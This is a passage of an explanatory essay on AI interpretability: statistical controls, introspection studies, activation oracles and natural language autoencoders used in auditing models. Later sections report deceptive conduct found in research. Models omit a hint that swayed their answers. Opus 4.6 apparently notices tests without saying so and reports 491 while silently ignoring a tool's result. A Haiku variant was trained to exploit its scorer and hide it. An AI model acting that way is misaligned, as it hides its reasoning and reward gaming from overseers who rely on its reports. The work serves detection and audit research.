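If a method finds an explanation even in a network with random weights, the explanation it finds in a trained network may not reflect anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

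Sutter and colleagues found similar results in networks when they used flexible alignment maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found apparently interpretable features. Readable features alone are therefore weak evidence of what a model learned.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the real network, then

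p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the customary threshold of 0.05.

In one test, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. When probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the randomized copies. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. Probes on the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45 percent of the variation. Randomized layers lowered this to about 38 percent, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the randomized ones.

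Despite these results, BERT's activations can still contain information about reviews. Much of that information is already in the words, and random layers pass it on. The control shows how much of what a probe detects is due to training, which is closer to what an analyst wants to know. Besides using copies with random weights, researchers can randomize one block of layers, use a partly trained version of the model, or shuffle the labels that a probe learns from.

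### Accounts as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to argue that researchers should treat every account as a statistical estimate. An analyst sees a limited number of inputs and interventions, and chooses the account that fits them best. The analyst should therefore state in advance which questions the account has to answer, what kinds of account are allowed, and how to measure errors. The average error is then

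L(e) = E[D(q, e)],

where D(q, e) is how far account e's answer to question q is from the network's real behavior, and E is the average over questions. If the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction counts as 1, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L.

Researchers usually report this accuracy as a single number. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen swaps come out as predicted, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. The interval accounts only for the random choice of swaps. A new search for the alignment map might produce a different map and score.

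The paper distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from three other problems: none of the allowed accounts may fit well, several incompatible ones may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim. More data helps with this uncertainty but not with the other three problems.

One objection is that better methods would make the proposal unnecessary. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It also exempts exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for ideas to test. The proposal can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favor their account, but it requires them to disclose the choice.

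### What the expert's sentence did to the explanation

Eftekharizadeh applied controls like these to the four models that had followed an expert's wrong suggestion but rarely mentioned it when explaining their answers. The suggestion affected the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, less than half as strongly as the others. The models could still have used their internal record of the expert's opinion when writing their explanations.

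Eftekharizadeh compared prompts that differed only in which wrong option the expert named. The model had to explain the same answer in each case. Eftekharizadeh measured the model's probabilities for the first token of its explanation, on a scale where a 100 percent change was as large as the shift that rewriting the expert's sentence would cause. Eftekharizadeh set the controls and pass marks before analyzing the final test data.

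The first test looked for a few parts of the network that accounted for most of the expert's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the best parts had 2.4 times the effect of similar parts chosen at random. On a separate set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2, and the signal was too weak compared with the variation between questions. The test therefore gave no reliable evidence that those parts accounted for most of the effect.

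In the second test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produced the explanation. This moved the outcome by 0.194, but activations from a prompt in which the expert had named the other option moved it by 0.189. After correcting a misalignment between positions in the two texts, Eftekharizadeh found no detectable difference between the two sources. The shift is therefore not evidence that the explanation uses the model's record of the expert's opinion, because inserting activations from another pass disturbed the explanation regardless of what they represented.

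The third test used a direction that recorded which option the expert had named. In all four models, this direction predicted differences in activations between prompts almost perfectly (R² of 0.94 to 0.97). Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activation along this direction or replaced it with its value from the prompt that named the other option.

| Model | R² | Largest effect of the direction | Result |
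|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | None detected | Fail |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | About 0.01% | Fail |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28% | Fail |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | 0.05% | Pass when replacing, fail when erasing |

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model was the strongest case. Erasing its direction had a clear effect, which was larger in all three repetitions than the effect of erasing a typical kind of random direction. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels for which option the expert had named. Erasing this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, but the rule required reliably less than 50 percent. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the result. The control isn't perfect, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, but most of the effect evidently didn't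 depend on correct labels.

The smallest model's pass is hard to interpret. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation along its direction, scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of the effect, but the edit along the real direction was nearly three times as large as the edits along the scrambled ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equally large edits along the scrambled directions would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65 percent, which is around the limit. Naming a different option also made the expert disagree with the answer the model was explaining, so the model may have responded to the disagreement rather than the option. Erasing the same direction had seemed to work on a smaller, preliminary set of questions, but the effect disappeared in the final test.

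Eftekharizadeh concludes that the models' use of the expert's opinion is "not established", which doesn't mean they didn't use it. The third test changed one direction at one position, in a layer chosen because the expert's option was easiest to read there. That layer was near the start of the network, where the activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt, and the model may use the information later or in another form. The expert's sentence also remains in the prompt, so the model could draw on it when explaining its answer without going through the tested position. In addition, some questions asked a model to justify an option it had not chosen. It therefore remains unclear whether these explanations are confabulations or leave out a cause that the model used.

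### Before overruling a model's explanation

A recovered account should meet six conditions before anyone uses it to reject what a model says about its own answer:

1. It disagrees with the model's explanation about the result of a specific intervention. For Haiku, this could be the swap that should change 95 to 85 if the model carries.
2. It predicts the results of interventions on new examples, including ones that differ from those used to find it.
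3. It still scores well under other reasonable kinds of ablation, and on individual prompts as well as on average.
4. It does clearly better than the same analysis on randomized networks and with scrambled labels, using edits of equal size.
5. Its interventions work through pathways that the network uses when nobody intervenes.
6. Any rival accounts that pass the same tests also contradict the model's explanation.

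## Training models to report their own computation

Meeting these conditions takes a lot of work, even for one kind of answer. It would be much easier if developers could train a model to explain itself correctly. If Lindsey and colleagues' conjecture is right, Haiku describes the school method because nothing in its training rewards explanations that match its internal steps. Developers could try adding such a reward.

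Training models to report their own computation is more promising if they have privileged access to their own workings, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model could, even when both have learned from the same evidence. Without that access, a model would be in the same position as an outside observer, like the people who only read about Nisbett and Wilson's experiments and guessed much the same causes for the participants' behavior as the participants did.

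### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by comparing how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the text it would write to continue a given sentence, without letting it write the continuation first. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about itself, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o, so Llama's advantage didn't come from being better at the task in general. Training GPT-4o on more examples didn't close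 the gap, since its accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35 percent.

They then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, with no further training on questions about itself. Its predictions partly followed the change. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new answer 35.4 percent of the time and its old one 21.7 percent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out the answer internally and then reading off its second character. Since a story takes many forward passes, this would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to name the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5 percent when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5 percent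 when predicting Llama.

A model that predicts its answers by simulating itself doesn't need information about how it computes them. Haiku could predict that its answer to 36+59 would end in 5 just by adding the numbers in its usual way and taking the last digit. This would work equally well whether or not its usual method involves carrying.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether such results show privileged access. A model's statements about itself may fit its own behavior best just because it resembles itself more than any other model does. The researchers therefore included nearly identical models among the 21 open models they tested, such as versions of one model that differed only in their random starting values. They measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, and separately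 asked it which was better English. If models had privileged access, a model's stated judgments should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found no such advantage. The match depended only on how similar the two models were, and an experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. But GPT-4o is very different from Llama, so similarity could account for part of Llama's advantage in predicting itself. A stricter version of Binder's test would train a model very similar to Llama to predict Llama.

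### Injected concepts

Both experiments compare a model's reports with its outputs, but in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey compares a model's reports with activations he has changed himself. To get a pattern for "all caps", for instance, he subtracts the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on text in capital letters. He then adds this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it notices an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In the all-caps example, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its reply, before its own words could have given it a clue.

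Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal to the network rather than pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state. Suppose an injection gives a model a strong tendency to write "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model could begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" without representing anything about itself. Lindsey therefore asks whether there is an injected thought, because a tendency to write "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He acknowledges that this test gives only indirect evidence for the fourth requirement.

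Another of his experiments tests something closer to post-hoc explanation. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. To make this judgment, the model must have used its earlier activations, which a faithful post-hoc explanation would also have to do. However, the model had not chosen "bread" in either case. The mechanism that let it check its earlier state also led it to claim a choice it hadn't made, as many participants did in the choice-blindness study.

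Several groups followed up on this work. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect a concept injected during an earlier exchange when a later message asks about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, conclude that detection doesn't depend on the concept, so a model can register that something happened without registering what. One of their controls replaces the model's first reply, "Ok", with the concept itself, such as "Blood". Another measures how many "yes" answers the wording alone produces by having a model read a transcript of a different model's session and judge whether that model received an injection. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), found that models also recognize random noise in their activations, which has no content to name.

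The prompts also need controls. Those in *Latent Introspection* and in Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tell the model that half the trials include an injection. A model that always answers "yes" would be right half the time, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

If detection is independent of content, Opus may have named the right concept through a process separate from detection. An injected concept makes related words more likely, so a model that has already answered "yes" and has to name something could name the right concept for that reason. A signal that something is unusual would not be enough for a model to explain its arithmetic, because it would also need information about what its activations represent.

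### Learning from interpretability tools

Belinda Li and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used interpretability tools to find out facts about one model, the target, and trained other models, called explainers, to state those facts. When a model explains itself in their experiments, the explainer is a copy of the target with this extra training, while the target stays unchanged. They asked three kinds of question:

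1. What does a feature respond to? The researchers insert the feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word. If the feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
2. What would happen if an activation were different? For example, the target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and the researchers swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
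3. What would happen without part of the prompt? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

For the first question, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the correct answers were existing labels for features from a sparse autoencoder. A language model judged how closely each explainer's descriptions matched the labels of 1,550 features that the explainer hadn't seen in training. The researchers also tested the explainers on complete activations, which have no labels, by measuring how well a description predicted where in a text the activation pattern would be strong.

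| Explainer | Match with feature labels (out of 100) | Prediction from complete activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, better of two versions | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

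The target's own copy outperformed Qwen3-8B and even a much larger Llama, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access. But its two siblings of the same size matched the labels about as well, with no statistically significant differences among the three. On a strict definition, a model doesn't have privileged access if its sibling can explain it equally well. Performance seems to depend on whether the explainer's activations resemble the target's. Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama also had to learn to translate the target's activations into their own, and training that translation in advance raised the larger Llama's score from 63.9 to 74.1. Song and colleagues had also found that similarity explained their results.

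If similarity to the target is the cause, the model itself and a sibling would both need far fewer examples than an unrelated model, so the choice between them may not matter in practice. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the target's own copy reached 71 percent of its final score on the labels, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own final score, which was lower.

Qwen3-8B was the target model for the other two questions. Its trained copy predicted the result of an activation swap entirely correctly in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0 percent for untrained Qwen. On the hint question, the same three models scored 83.4, 58.1 and 8.9 percent. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of cases, but untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 percent. Models in earlier hint experiments also left out this kind of influence, and training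 largely corrected the omission here.

This comparison included no other model from Qwen's family, so the whole family may again share Qwen's advantage. The question also mentions the hint. A user who asks "Why did you choose B?" may not know there was a hint, and an explainer that can assess a hint when someone points to it might still not bring it up.

### Mistakes in the training answers

An explainer trained this way inherits the errors of the tools that supply its training answers. For example, a feature's label may fit the passages someone looked at but not others. Training can average out some of these errors. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions predicted its features' activity slightly better than the labels did (45.1 against 43.3), which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels.

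Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that a tool makes every time. Suppose attribution graphs always missed the step where Haiku carries a digit. After training on those graphs, Haiku would report that it doesn't carry, just as fluently as it now reports that it does. It would also score well when tested on more graphs from the same tool.

Activation swaps are safer training data because researchers can observe what the network does after a swap. But a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway, so an explainer could predict the result correctly without describing the usual computation. When much depends on a trained explainer's explanation, Li and colleagues recommend checking it against more rigorous methods.

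### Activation oracles

The explainers that describe features are a kind of verbalizer, a language model trained to turn activations into text. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, studied oracles of a kind introduced by Adam Karvonen and others in 2025. The target reads a prompt, and the researchers record its activations at the last ten positions in one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the target's activation hₖ to the oracle's activation rₖ:

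r̃ₖ = rₖ + s‖rₖ‖ · hₖ/‖hₖ‖.

The formula rescales the target's activation to the length of the oracle's activation, and s, normally 1, sets its strength. The original oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the target's instructions or the words near the recorded position.

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on target models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles named the word in 17 to 65 percent of cases. Results depended heavily on which layer the activations came from. One oracle scored 41 percent with activations from three-quarters of the way through the target and 6 percent with activations from halfway.

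The oracles' stated confidence was not a reliable sign that their answers were right. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100 percent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, and its average confidence was higher when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the oracle gave the same answer was a much better way to measure confidence. When the researchers knew the 20 possible words, they could also have the oracle score each one, which gave the most accurate answers and best separated right answers from wrong ones. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list, and a specific question can itself suggest an answer.

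### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a version from Anthropic in which the compressed form is ordinary text. It needs neither questions nor known answers. One copy of the target, the verbalizer V, writes a description of an activation h. A second copy, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average error,

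L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some pairs drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They later penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of these summaries. The pairs explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance after the first stage and 60 to 80 percent after the full training.

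The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

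The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognized a test without saying so. They counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness of being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4 percent (2 of 50 transcripts), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

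In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with access to the descriptions could find the cause without seeing the training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agents.

### How much the descriptions make up

Many details in the descriptions are wrong. For a passage on Korean history, a description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

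Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text the target model had read. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and an autoencoder that Lek's group had trained produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The descriptions were still very informative. A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

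In three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in its Claude models. Neither result measures how often the descriptions are false about the activations. A description can be true without support in the preceding text, for example if it says that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" and the model does plan to.

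Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstruction depends on. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from one released autoencoder's descriptions with a false alternative and reran the reconstructor. The reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2 percent of the claims. This is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 percent of the time. Still, the score evidently reflects a text's general subject much more than its details.

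Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" for some other object, and the reconstructor would learn which object it meant. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true words but got little information from the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But a code made of ordinary nouns might survive both changes, because the new text would still mention a mirror.

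### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that better reconstruction can't establish that a description is true. The reconstructor has to identify an activation to rebuild it, and a text can make this possible without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". Listing those words may be enough to identify the state, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the reconstruction score.

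The Dallas example shows the same gap. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model reached Texas. Swapping Texas with California tested what Texas does in the computation, but a reconstruction score doesn't test this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests of this kind. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activations while it was writing a couplet. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often.

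Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence comes from the model's behavior after the change, and that the reconstruction score adds nothing to it. They also think the results don't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs. Similarly, descriptions mention testing more often on real tests than in ordinary use, which shows that some state distinguishes the two, but that state might represent artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested.

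The criticism applies more to how people may read the descriptions than to how Anthropic's researchers use them, because the researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where they matter most, such as when a model has a hidden goal that nobody planted. Their reply is too pessimistic if a description implies something about behavior. An investigator can't observe the goal directly but can change the activation and see whether the model stops pursuing it.

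### Proposed remedies

Šekrst and Geld propose that verbalizers report what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does. Researchers would test a sample of the claims about what states do by editing each claim and steering the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. They would label untested claims as hypotheses, publish the error rate for claims that can be checked, and require stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. The procedure is sensible, but nobody has yet measured how much it improves the descriptions.

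Lek and colleagues changed the training objective. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as "east or west". This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the original objective gives the verbalizer no reward for the information. Their method, Flow-NLA, instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" now shows that the original pointed east. On three models, the method kept much of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. It still rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, so it can reward a false statement.

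To fix this, Dingeto trains the target model alongside small linear classifiers that learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and adds a penalty to the target's training when they fail. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The result was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Separate probes could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with near zero for the control.

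The probes were more useful for detecting false claims. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions so that they contained false claims but still got good reconstruction scores. Probes on the specially trained Pythia ranked true claims above false ones 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for probes on the ordinary version, which is about the same as guessing. But developers have to choose the content in advance, and finding a fact in the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model used it.

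### From states to steps

None of these methods yet produces an algorithm with its steps in order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their autoencoders currently give no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements. Each autoencoder reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Reading more layers would help only partly. Suppose accurate verbalizers at successive layers of Haiku described the states for 36+59 as "near 92", "ends in 5" and finally "95". The absence of a carry would count against Haiku's explanation. But the descriptions wouldn't show whether Haiku computed the estimate and the final digit independently or used one to get the other, which is where its method differs from the school method.

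One of Anthropic's audits had the same limit. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at that answer instead of the tool's. They outlined the steps, but the researchers used an attribution graph to check how the earlier answer led to the one Opus reported.

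Li comes closest to asking for an algorithm in the second question, which is about what depends on what. With enough correct answers, an analyst could work out which intermediate results feed into which others. So far, the trained copy of Qwen is right 64 percent of the time on simple facts such as capitals, and each swap replaces activations across a quarter of the layers, which is too coarse to separate most steps.

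Developers could try the same training on arithmetic by teaching a copy of Haiku to predict the results of swaps between sums. They could then ask it about the swap that should change 95 to 85 if Haiku carries. If the copy's explanation was that Haiku carries, but it predicted that the answer would stay at 95, the two would conflict. An analyst could then test the prediction by running the swap, if someone had first found where a carry would be.
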